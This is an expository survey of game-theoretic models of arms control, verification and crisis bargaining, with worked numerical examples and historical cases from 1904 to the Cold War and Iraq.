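Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. With estimates this far apart, the two states' combined losses from war would have had to equal about half the value of what was at stake for both to see a bargaining zone. According to Fearon, much of the disagreement came from Japan's better intelligence about Russian forces and its knowledge of its own reformed army. Sharing this information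 might have produced a settlement, but a weaker Japan would have made the same claims, and revealing war plans as proof could have spoiled the attack.

Statements of resolve can also be dismissed as bluffs. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is more believable when backed by a step that a bluffing state would hesitate to take, such as mobilising its army, but Fearon notes that such steps can themselves raise the risk of war.

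Private information and a motive to lie are common even in disputes that end peacefully. *War Is in the Error Term* therefore treats Fearon's conditions as necessary but not sufficient for war, and argues that whether any particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

### When only the costs are secret

Fearon's conclusion about private information assumes a specific procedure, in which one state takes some territory and the other either accepts the loss or fights. Real crises have no standard procedure, so in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) study every procedure that ends in either a settlement or a war, including direct talks, threats and mediation. Like Myerson and Satterthwaite, they use the revelation principle to do this. They require agreements to be voluntary in the strict sense that either state can reject the final terms and fight,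 after considering what the offer reveals about its rival.

Suppose both states know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but each keeps its own cost of war secret, and that cost could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Whatever their costs, A would accept a 60 percent share and B would concede it, so an arbitrator could propose a 60–40 split without asking either state anything. Fey and Ramsay's historical example of this kind of uncertainty is Britain in the 1930s, which was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go.

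They also prove that if costs can be as low as zero, any procedure that always avoids war must give every type of A, and every type of B, an average share equal to its known chance of winning. If some behaviour earned a larger share without risking war, every type would adopt it. A state can therefore profit from its willingness to fight only if the procedure sometimes leads to war.

As in the inspections treaty, a state that can make a final offer may prefer to gamble. If B's own cost is 0.1 and A's cost is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, offering A 0.6 guarantees B 0.1 more than it would get by fighting. Offering 0.5 raises B's expected gain to about 0.13 but leads to war a third of the time.

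The 60–40 split also depends on agreement about the odds. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, B thinks A's chance is 0.5, and both sides' costs are close to zero, no division is acceptable to both.

### When strength is secret

Now suppose A would win with probability 0.4 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong. A knows which it is, while B considers the two equally likely. War reduces each side's payoff by c, and both know c. The zone runs from 0.4 − c to 0.4 + c if A is weak, and from 0.8 − c to 0.8 + c if A is strong. A zone exists in either case, but B does not know which one applies, because its own limit depends on A's secret.

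Suppose c is 0.05 and B believes whatever A says about its strength. B might then offer 0.4 to an A that claims to be weak and 0.8 to one that claims to be strong, so a weak A would double its share by lying. Both types value territory equally, so a weak A can always imitate a strong one as long as nothing it says or does leads to war. Any procedure that always avoids war must therefore give both types the same share on average.

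This common share has to be at least 0.8 − c, or a strong A would fight. B learns nothing from an offer that is the same for both types, so it still puts A's chance of winning at 0.6 and concedes at most 0.6 + c. Both conditions hold only if

0.8 − c ≤ 0.6 + c, or c ≥ 0.1.

| Cost of war to each side (c) | Zone if A is weak | Zone if A is strong | Shares for A that always avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
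| 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.75 to 0.85 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70 only |
| 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Fey and Ramsay prove the general version, in which both sides may have secrets about their strength. They take the strongest type of A's estimate of the chance that A wins and subtract the strongest type of B's estimate of the same chance. Some procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if the total cost of war is at least as large as this difference, but none can if the cost is smaller. In the example the difference is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so each side's cost must be at least 0.1.

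With c at 0.05, some risk of war is needed to discourage a weak A from lying. The smallest possible risk follows from what each side would accept. Let w be the probability that a strong A ends up fighting, and suppose a weak A never does. A strong A settles only for 0.75 or more. If a weak A imitated it, the weak A would get at least 0.75 with probability 1 − w and a war worth 0.35 with probability w, so honesty must pay at least as well. B accepts a settlement only if A's share is no more than A's expected chance of winning plus 0.05. Averaged over all settlements, this allows 0.85 for each strong A and 0.45 for each weak one. Adding the two equally likely types gives

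0.75(1 − w) + 0.75(1 − w) + 0.35w ≤ 0.85(1 − w) + 0.45,

so w must be at least 2/3. Making a weak A fight as well would only tighten the condition. Since A is strong half the time, even the best procedure leaves a one-in-three risk of war.

A final offer by B does worse. Offering 0.75 would satisfy both types but leave B with only 0.25. Offering 0.35 would satisfy only a weak A, but B would average 0.40, counting the wars against a strong A. B therefore offers 0.35 and goes to war half the time. It would offer enough to satisfy both types only if c were at least 0.2, twice the threshold for the best procedure. Fey and Ramsay find the same ratio in a model by William Reed, in which one state makes an offer and the other's strength is uniformly distributed.

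An outsider could also secure peace with a subsidy. At c = 0.05, a strong A needs 0.75 and B needs 0.35, a total of 1.10 for a territory worth 1. A subsidy worth a tenth of the territory would cover the difference. But Fey and Ramsay show that when c is small and the possible strengths are far apart, the subsidy can approach the value of the whole territory.

These results assume that the two sides' secrets are independent and that both know what war would cost. The second assumption may be reasonable for some crises. Fey and Ramsay cite the war of 1973, when Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well its army would handle a surprise attack on two fronts. Their 2009 draft also considers states that know only that war is wasteful, but not its exact value to each side. Every procedure then carries some risk of war. The best one settles the most destructive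 disputes peacefully but lets some less costly ones end in war.

### An arms race instead of a war

The alternative to an arms control treaty is often an arms race. In this version of the model, p is A's share of influence at the end of an unrestrained race, and cA and cB are what the race costs each state. A treaty could give A an agreed share from the start, for instance through unequal caps on weapons. If the states can divide influence this way, the formula for the zone stays the same.

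A bargaining zone is no longer certain to exist, though. War almost always hurts both sides, but a state may gain from racing if it wants more weapons to face a third country or expects to sell the technology it develops. If racing brings A a net benefit of 0.1 and B a net loss of 0.05, A needs at least p + 0.1 and B concedes at most p + 0.05, so no treaty suits both. If neither state knows whether the other would benefit from a race, neither knows whether a deal is possible, as in the inspections treaty.

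The result for private costs still holds if both states agree on how the race would end. A fixed ratio of weapons could then suit both states, however expensive each privately thinks the race would be. They are more likely to agree on how it would end when the race depends on visible shipyards than when it depends on secret research.

Almost the same problem of imitation arises here. If A's research programme would bring it a share of either 0.4 or 0.8, and only A knows which, a treaty that every type would sign exists only if the race costs each side at least 0.1. A strong A might convince B by showing its research, but B could then copy the work. If A keeps the research secret, B cannot tell a real breakthrough from a bluff.

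Failed talks are less final in an arms race than in these models, where war settles the dispute at once. Rivals can race for a year, learn from each other's budgets and tests, and return to the talks. Early disagreement may therefore only delay a deal, although the states still pay for that year of racing. The models also assume that a settlement delivers the agreed shares, but a treaty that gives A 70% of the influence is worth less to B if A can go on arming in secret.

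### When the agreement itself changes the alternatives

A state that disarms may be unable to recover its old position if the agreement later collapses. Its rival can then threaten to withdraw and demand better terms. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, studies this problem when neither side knows how much the agreement would weaken the other. In his example, if North and South Korea both cut their forces, each side's position would depend heavily on how much its ally, China or the United States, would help in an emergency, and South Korea would find it especially hard to judge China's intentions.

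In his model, states choose between shallow cooperation, which they can reverse fairly easily, and deep cooperation, which brings a larger joint gain but is harder to undo. Deep cooperation greatly worsens a vulnerable state's outside option but only slightly worsens a nonvulnerable state's. The states first announce their types, vulnerable or nonvulnerable, then propose a level of cooperation and a side payment. After changing their policies, they learn each other's true type and bargain again over the gains. Each receives half the joint gain, plus half the difference between its own outside option and its partner's.

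Suppose deep cooperation produces a joint gain of 2, shallow cooperation produces 1, and having no agreement produces 0. A breakdown after deep cooperation would leave a nonvulnerable state at −1 and a vulnerable one at −4. Two states of the same type would each receive 1 from deep cooperation, but in a mixed pair the nonvulnerable state would receive 2.5 and the vulnerable one −0.5.

If both types were known, the nonvulnerable state could pay the vulnerable one in advance. A payment of 0.5 would make up for the vulnerable state's loss, and a payment of 1 would leave it as well off as under shallow cooperation. When types are secret, a nonvulnerable state would claim to be vulnerable. This reverses the incentive in Fearon's setting, where a weak state gains by seeming strong. With a payment of 0.5, the false claim would raise the state's payoff from 1 to 1.5 if its partner were also nonvulnerable,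 because it would collect the compensation, and from 2 to 2.5 if its partner were vulnerable, because it would avoid paying.

Urpelainen concludes that when one state is vulnerable and the other is not, they cannot combine honest announcements with deep cooperation, even when the gains would easily cover the compensation. They can settle for shallow cooperation, in which neither side can exploit the other later. The nonvulnerable state still has some reason to lie, because claiming to be vulnerable may draw a truly vulnerable partner into deep cooperation. The vulnerable state may therefore have to pay the nonvulnerable one to be honest.

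Urpelainen's formula implies that this payment becomes unnecessary once most states are nonvulnerable, but this appears to rest on an algebraic slip. Compensation rewards lying whichever type of partner a state faces, so the two effects should be added, but the formula subtracts one from the other. With the numbers above, honesty without a payment requires at least 80% of states to be nonvulnerable. At 60%, the vulnerable state has to pay 0.5, its entire gain from shallow cooperation. Below 60%, no payment it would accept is large enough. The correction does not affect the main result, that mixed pairs cannot cooperate deeply when both announce their types honestly.

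Asking states about their vulnerability can even reduce cooperation. If 60% of states are nonvulnerable, a vulnerable state that knows nothing about its partner expects 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 from deep cooperation, so every pair could sign a deep agreement without asking. If states announced their types honestly, only pairs of the same type would sign, or 52% of all pairs. Vulnerable states would be better off on average and nonvulnerable states worse off, so they would disagree about whether to set up a forum for such announcements.

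The model applies only if exploitation would harm the vulnerable state more than cooperation would benefit it. With these numbers, deep cooperation worth more than 3 would benefit that state even without compensation. Urpelainen also assumes that states can make credible side payments and commit to the procedure, which is optimistic for rivals who distrust each other. He acknowledges that dropping either assumption would make deep cooperation harder. The assumption that states learn each other's true type before they renegotiate also fits some weapons agreements poorly. For example, South Korea might not learn how far China would support the North until a crisis.

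A state could show that it is vulnerable by taking a burdensome step, if that step were less burdensome for vulnerable states than for others. Urpelainen doubts that such steps are easy to find, since nonvulnerable states can usually adapt their policies more easily. He also considers handing the agreement over to an international organisation, which could prevent one side from reopening the terms, but only if the organisation can carry out the policy itself. In arms control, governments usually keep control of their own forces, so an organisation that only monitors them could not stop the stronger state from threatening to rearm to get better terms.

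## How verification moves each side's limit

In most of the models so far, states carry out the agreements they sign. If a state can arm in secret, its rival will sign only if it expects to catch cheating, which often requires inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help the rival in a war, and both sides' limits then move. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of cheating is not enough to explain why arms control fails, because a state that intends to comply can prove it by letting the other side inspect.

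### Who arms and who monitors

In their model, A monitors and B may arm, like the demanding state and the host in the inspections treaty. Each period, A either takes a costly step against B, such as counter-arming or invading, or offers B a share of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides in secret whether to invest in arms. The investment may fail, but if it succeeds, everyone sees that B is stronger, and A has to offer more from then on. A may also detect a failed attempt, and is more likely to if B is open to monitoring. The monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false alarm.

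Without a deal, B arms and stays closed, and A either tolerates this or responds with an arms race or a war. A knows that B will arm, but B still stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict.

Under a deal, A offers B better terms for as long as it sees no cheating. B can stay closed if A's own spies and satellites are good enough. With discounting folded into the cost of arming, the condition for such a deal is

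[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ(W − V) − c.

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. S is what the deal saves the two sides, W is B's value once armed, V is B's value if A punishes it, and c is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most A can offer B for complying, times the chance that B loses it by cheating, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

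Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 100 in total. An arms race would leave A with 55 and B with 30 and destroy the other 15. A successful attempt to arm would leave B with 80, which is 50 more than it would have after an arms race. Each attempt lowers B's total by 1 and has a one-in-five chance of success per year, so B's temptation is 0.2 × 50 − 1 = 9. If τ is the share of failed attempts that A detects, the condition is 15 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 9, which holds only if A detects at least half of them.

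If A's intelligence services detect only a quarter of violations, B will keep a treaty only if it is worth at least 52.5 to B. A wants at least the 55 it would get from the race. Together they need 107.5, but there is only 100 to share, so the bargaining zone is empty.

The condition also implies that a weapon is easier to limit when B would take longer to build it or gain less from it, because A's monitoring then doesn't have to be as good. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less to a state that already faces a hundred.

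### When no level of monitoring works

Inspectors can raise the chance that cheating is detected. If they learn nothing beyond what the treaty covers, this only makes a deal easier to reach. With a 75% chance of detection, B needs 41.25 to stay honest, and the two sides together need 96.25. Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspections reveal nothing else, some level of monitoring short of certain detection always supports a deal, however tempting it would be to cheat.

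The proof relies on periods being so short that B can't gain much before A reacts. If B's chance of success within a year were 40% instead of 20%, its temptation would be 19, more than the 15 that the deal saves, and even certain detection would not be enough to deter it. A rapid, decisive breakthrough is therefore harder to control than the stated result suggests.

Suppose inspectors also learn where B's forces are weak. This makes an arms race or a war more attractive to A, so A needs more from the treaty to keep to it. But B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which limits how much A can get. In the example, that option is worth 39 to B (−1 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30), so the treaty cannot give A more than 61.

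The table shows the total the two sides need to keep the treaty. A bargaining zone exists if that total is 100 or less. Each 25-point rise in the chance of detection shifts 1 unit of the value of a race from B to A in the third column, and 6 units in the last column.

| Chance of detection | Inspectors learn nothing else | They learn a little else | They learn a lot else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no inspectors) | 107.5 | 107.5 | 107.5 |
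| 50% | 100 | 100.3 | 102 |
| 75% | 96.3 | 96.8 | 106 |
| 100% | 94 | 97 | 112 |

In the last column, no level of monitoring works. Deterring B from cheating takes a two-thirds chance of detection, but once the chance is above one half, A would rather use what it has learned than keep the treaty. Coe and Vaynman call the first threshold the transparency requirement and the second the security requirement. If the transparency requirement is higher than the security requirement, the zone is empty at every level of monitoring.

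In this example, each state knows the other's limit exactly, and the only secret is whether B is currently arming. A mediator or a better bargaining procedure would therefore not help, but a sensor that reveals less could open a zone. In the inspections treaty with private limits, a zone often exists but the states miss it. A mediator or a better procedure could help them find it, but better sensors would not. An outside observer would see failed talks in both cases.

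In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and monitor. Inspections can then prevent a deal if they are dangerous enough to either state. Both versions assume that a host that expels the inspectors recovers the military position it had before they came. This assumption favors the host, because in practice an inspector who has found a bunker still knows where it is after leaving the country.

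The severity of the trade-off depends on what the treaty limits and what else is near the inspection sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on building weapons from it. States produce the material slowly at a few large plants. Building the weapon is a small, quick job that a state could do at almost any military base, so inspectors would have to visit many bases and would see much more. The trade-off is also milder for a country with a free press and civilian-run plants, because it has fewer secrets near the inspection sites.

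### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed the suspension. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, which had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the war. Important parts of the weapons programmes became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

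Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam feared for his life. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. That pattern would also fit a state hiding weapons in its palaces, but recordings of Saddam's meetings support the fear explanation. In them, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

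Iraq departs from the model in one way, because American officials were wrong about Saddam's limit, which the model rules out. They mostly didn't realise how dangerous the inspections were for him, and took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This assumes that Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power, which is doubtful given its efforts to remove him.

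Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so a treaty would have needed inspectors. Inspections in defeated Germany had shown that such a system could work, but Britain didn't want inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections therefore risked weakening an ally's confidence as well as helping an enemy's spies, so the trade-off can be broader than in the model.

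One rival explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference transcripts and internal papers, where each government tended to call its own most important weapons defensive.

They compare failed Cold War talks with later, successful talks on similar weapons. In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they could not accept inspections of their own production plants either. In 1972, the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites for verification. Satellites could count launchers but not the missiles themselves, so the treaty limited launchers.

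Other things besides satellites changed between 1964 and 1972. The Soviet Union had been behind in 1964, so a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. By the early 1970s, it was launching space rockets from sites that looked quite different from its missile silos, which made military rockets easier to identify. The comparison supports the theory but can't show how much of the difference came from better satellites.

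The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a closer test, because the treaty needed inspections. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could easily miss them. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, which the Soviet Union rejected as spying. When a treaty became likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to US stealth and radar plants, and the CIA suggested dropping inspections altogether.

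A narrower kind of inspection solved much of the problem. The Soviet Union made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, in the same factory as the SS-25, which it would allow, and the two missiles had identical first stages. American engineers developed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide disorder and incompetence. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, conclude that states can change their view of what they must keep secret.

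### What would count against the theory

Coe and Vaynman predict that states will agree to limits without inspections only if they think their own intelligence is good enough to deter cheating, and that they will agree to inspections only if the host thinks them safe enough. If either form of monitoring would work, states should reach a deal. Repeated failures to reach a deal when satellites were plainly good enough to deter cheating would count against the theory, as would a lasting treaty with inspections that the host considered a grave danger.

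These tests require evidence of what officials believed before they knew the outcome. Otherwise, a researcher could call the trade-off severe whenever talks failed and mild whenever they succeeded. The best such evidence is a 1951 CIA report. The agency analysed which side would learn more from inspections and recommended limiting them, although it considered them the only way to ensure full Soviet disclosure. The evidence on the missile treaty is weaker because some of it comes from participants' later memoirs.

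The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an awkward case for Coe and Vaynman's theory. States agreed, without any inspections, to ban weapons that are very hard to detect, and the Soviet Union then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman define a deal as an outcome in which nobody arms, so the convention does not count as one. But under that definition, their theory is better at explaining which treaties states keep than which ones they sign.

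Many historians put more weight on domestic politics, especially on hawks who opposed any treaty that might let the other side cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspections were harmless, governments could accept as many as the hawks wanted. This reply is persuasive about hawks who are really worried about cheating, but not about those who want to build the weapons anyway.

They also calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That shows how much was at stake in these cases, but not how often the trade-off prevented an agreement.

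### Weapons that look like civilian technology

Almost every military technology has a civilian version, but some technologies are much harder to control than others. A treaty needs more monitoring when the military and civilian versions look alike. If the armed forces and the economy use the technology widely, less monitoring is safe, because inspectors will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

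Nuclear technology mainly has the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the two uses look much the same from outside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. During the talks that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

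Heavy guns and armour make warships easy to recognise, but an inspector in a shipyard could also learn about many other vessels. States have therefore tended to monitor naval limits from a distance.

Satellites developed both problems in the 1970s. Armies and businesses were by then using them for many purposes. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

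Hostility between the superpowers can't fully explain these failures, because the two signed other arms control treaties in 1979 and 1987. States have agreed to almost no limits on cyber weapons and drones, which combine the same two problems, as AI probably will. Limiting what states do with such technologies may be easier than limiting what they own. Destroying a satellite is hard to hide, for example, but if a treaty bans only the attack, other states can't detect a violation until the satellite is gone.

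### When doubt makes a treaty worth trying

In the models of the previous sections, uncertainty about the other side usually makes agreement harder, but Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty about whether a rival would keep a treaty can also make agreement possible. A state has no reason to sign if it is certain that its rival would cheat, but a closely monitored treaty may be worth the risk once the state becomes less certain.

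For Vaynman, an increase in uncertainty is a shift from a firm belief towards even odds. A state that thought its rival was 90% likely to be strongly tempted to cheat might lower that estimate to 60%. It still thinks its rival is probably strongly tempted, but now sees a real chance that a treaty would hold.

Suppose a state can rely on informal restraint, sign a treaty that only requires each side to report its activities, or sign one with intensive inspections. If the rival is honest, these options are worth 4, 3 and 2 to the state, because monitoring is burdensome. If the rival cheats, they are worth −6, −2 and −0.5, because monitoring limits the damage. Having no restraint is worth 0.

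| Chance that the rival cheats | Informal restraint | Treaty with reporting | Treaty with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Reporting |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | Inspections |
| 90% | −5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | No restraint |

Vaynman calls the move from 10% to 30% hedging and the move from 90% to 60% risking. Both produce a treaty where there was none before. In hedging, states that used to trust each other without a treaty now want a written agreement with light monitoring. In risking, states that expected to be cheated now try an agreement, but only with strong monitoring.

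But the two paths affect cooperation differently. In the example, risking raises the state's expected gain from 0 to 0.5, while hedging coincides with a fall from 3 to 1.5. States sign a hedging treaty because trust is declining, and the treaty replaces restraint that already existed. Counting treaties therefore overstates how much new cooperation comes from uncertainty.

Vaynman expects this kind of doubt to come mainly from domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader or widespread protests. These events make a rival's past behaviour a less reliable guide without showing what it will do next. In late 1986, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections. Egel and Vaynman also argue that arms control does not require trust. A state needs to believe that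 its rival sees some benefit in a deal, but it can negotiate without assuming that the rival will comply.

Vaynman tests the theory using her dataset of about 225 agreements. She also includes pairs of rivals that signed nothing, because she could not tell from treaties alone whether upheaval makes signing more likely. She measures upheaval by changes of leaders and cabinets and by demonstrations, riots and strikes. Separate statistical models cover whether a pair of states signs an agreement and how much monitoring the agreement includes. She also accounts for the states' earlier beliefs about each other, because the theory predicts light monitoring between states that used to trust each other and intensive monitoring between those that did not.

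Vaynman follows the process more closely in four case studies. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the main example of risking. She describes the Lahore Declaration of 1999, in which India and Pakistan agreed to measures such as notifying each other of missile tests, as a hedge on détente. Both countries had recently changed governments. She treats the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel as a risk after war. It followed food riots in Egypt and the election of a new governing party in Israel. The fourth case is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a bargain between unequal opponents that came after mass protests in Iran in 2009 and a change of president there in 2013.

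Upheaval changes more than beliefs, which complicates all these tests. A new leader may want a treaty, and a government facing riots may need to spend less on weapons. Either could produce an agreement even if the rival felt no new doubt. The treaties in her dataset that victors imposed are also weak evidence, because the loser's consent mattered less. The differences in monitoring are therefore more informative than the number of treaties. A government's need to save money might explain why it signs, but it doesn't explain why former enemies would choose inspections while former partners choose reporting.

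### Why doubt can help or hurt

Vaynman's conclusion is compatible with the earlier models, partly because each concerns a different kind of uncertainty. In the inspections treaty, each state is unsure what terms the other would accept. In Fearon's model of war, the states may disagree about who would win. Coe and Vaynman's monitoring state knows both but cannot see whether its rival is arming. Vaynman's states are unsure how tempted the rival would be to break an agreement.

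The starting belief matters too, even when the uncertainty is of the same kind. In two of the earlier examples, a demanding state needs six inspections. If it knows that the host's limit is five, it has no reason to negotiate. If a change of government makes a limit of seven equally likely, the demanding state can ask for seven, and the chance of a treaty rises from zero to one half.

A demanding state that needs only two inspections can be sure of a treaty by asking for four if it knows that four is the host's limit. If the limit is equally likely to be four or ten, the state does better on average by asking for ten (an expected gain of 4 instead of 2), but the chance of a treaty falls to one half. Doubt tends to make a treaty less likely when states start out sure that a deal is possible, and more likely when they start out sure that it isn't.

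Doubt about a rival's intentions opens a bargaining zone only if the monitoring is safe enough. A state that is newly willing to risk a treaty will demand intensive inspections, which the other side will refuse if they would expose too much. Both conditions held for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The change of leadership in Moscow gave Washington reason to doubt its old assumptions, and the new leaders decided that inspections were less dangerous than their generals claimed. The treaty is good evidence that these two explanations can work together, but it can't show which mattered more.

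## How the sides can learn whether a zone exists

Codebreakers occasionally discover a rival's limit directly, but most governments have to infer it from what the rival says and does. Since both sides have reason to misstate their limits, a statement or action is evidence of a state's limit only if a state with a different limit would have said or done something else.

### Waiting for the other side to concede

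Delay can sort hosts by their limits, because a host with more to gain from a treaty loses more by waiting. Suppose a treaty would be useful for only four years. The demanding state asks for six inspections a year now but will settle for five if talks resume a year later. A host with a limit of b inspections a year gains 4(b − 6) by accepting now and 3(b − 5) by waiting, so it accepts now only if b is at least 9. Hosts with limits between 5 and 9 wait, and hosts with limits below 5 never sign.

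The sorting fails if hosts expect a bigger concession. If they think the demand will fall to three, even a host with a limit of 10 gains more by waiting (21 instead of 16). The demanding state would find it hard to promise not to go that low, because each refusal is evidence that the host's limit is low.

A longer treaty also weakens the sorting. If the treaty would be useful for T years, only hosts with limits of at least T + 5 immediately accept six inspections. Every host with a limit of 7 or more therefore accepts when T is two, but no host with a limit of 10 or less accepts when T is more than five, because losing one year matters little compared with many years of lighter inspections.

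Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, a treaty is easier to enforce, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms. This challenges the common view that such states cooperate more easily. In his model, two states must choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one, and the talks last until one side gives in. They then have to keep the agreement, and any detected violation ends cooperation for good.

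Suppose a state earns z a year from the treaty, would earn g a year by cheating, and would lose c a year if the treaty collapsed. If the other side needs L years to detect and answer a violation, and the state discounts the future at rate r, it complies as long as

rL ≤ ln[(g + c)/(g − z)].

With g = 2, c = 1 and z = 0.5, the right side is 0.69. A state that discounts the future by 10% a year would comply even if detection took almost seven years. At 50% a year, it would comply only if detection took less than 17 months.

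Patience has the opposite effect on the talks. In one version of the model, each state's yearly loss from having no agreement is secret and lies between 1 and 2, where 1 is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal. At a discount rate of r, a state with loss c holds out for (1/r) ln[c/(2(c − 1))] years. If r is 10%, a state with a loss of 2 concedes at once, one with a loss of 1.5 after four years, and one with a loss of 1.1 after 17. Holding out is believable evidence of a low loss because a state with a high loss would lose too much by waiting as long.

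Fearon gives the average wait as (ln 8 − 1)/r, or almost eleven years at this discount rate. That appears to be the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given up. The talks end when the less stubborn state gives up, after an average of (1 − ln 2)/r, or about three years. With either formula, halving the discount rate doubles the wait. Fearon acknowledges that if states can propose compromises between the two deals, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement, while others still predict long delays.

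Both states in his model would accept either deal, so they learn from delay who will get the better one, not whether a zone exists. When they are also unsure whether a zone exists, a long refusal could mean that there is none or that the other side is holding out for better terms. Suppose the demanding state at first thinks there is a 50% chance of a zone, and that a host whose limit leaves room for a deal would have a 20% chance of conceding each year. After three years of refusals, the demanding state's estimate would fall only to 34%.

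The early Cold War shows how hard it is to tell an empty zone from a side holding out for better terms. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine, in which case the zone was empty. Fearon thinks Dulles was holding out for better terms in the wider Cold War, in which case a zone may have existed. The memo shows that Dulles expected to gain by waiting, but not that he would have accepted any of the terms on offer at the time.

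A deadline can shorten the wait if both sides believe it will hold. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the next major case Fearon describes, negotiators let such deadlines pass three times.

### Talk that costs nothing

Words can help when the two sides want the same outcome but each fears that the other doesn't. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two states that decide at the same moment whether to buy a new weapon. A state's cost of arming, c, is secret. In the following example it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 8, and the table shows what a state receives:

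| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| State arms | −c | 0.027 − c |
| State does not arm | −10 | 0 |

Only states with a cost of arming below 0.027, about one in 300, want to arm whatever the rival does. Every other state would refrain if it were sure that its rival would too. But states with slightly higher costs also arm, because their rival might be one of those few, and this raises the share of states that arm to 0.8%. That gives more states a reason to arm, which raises the share to 1.3%, and so on until every state arms. This happens whenever the share of states with costs below c, multiplied by the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, is at least c for every possible c. Here the product is 1.25c, so an arms race is certain, even though almost every pair of states would have been content without one.

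Now let each state first announce that it is a "hawk" or a "dove". The announcement costs nothing and binds nobody. If only the toughest states called themselves hawks, their rivals would arm in response, so the toughest would call themselves doves instead. Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious equilibrium in which the states in the middle identify themselves:

| Type | Cost of arming | Share of states | Announcement |
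|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.75 | 9.4% | Dove |
| Fairly tough | 0.75 to 1 | 3.1% | Hawk |
| Normal | Above 1 | 87.5% | Dove |

If both states call themselves hawks, both refrain from arming. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove, normal states refrain and very tough ones arm. A fairly tough state mainly wants to match its rival, so it calls itself a hawk, because it then always knows what the rival will do. A very tough state wants an unarmed rival, so it poses as a dove. A normal state knows that about one in ten self-described doves is lying, but the expected loss from trusting one (0.97) is smaller than its cost of arming.

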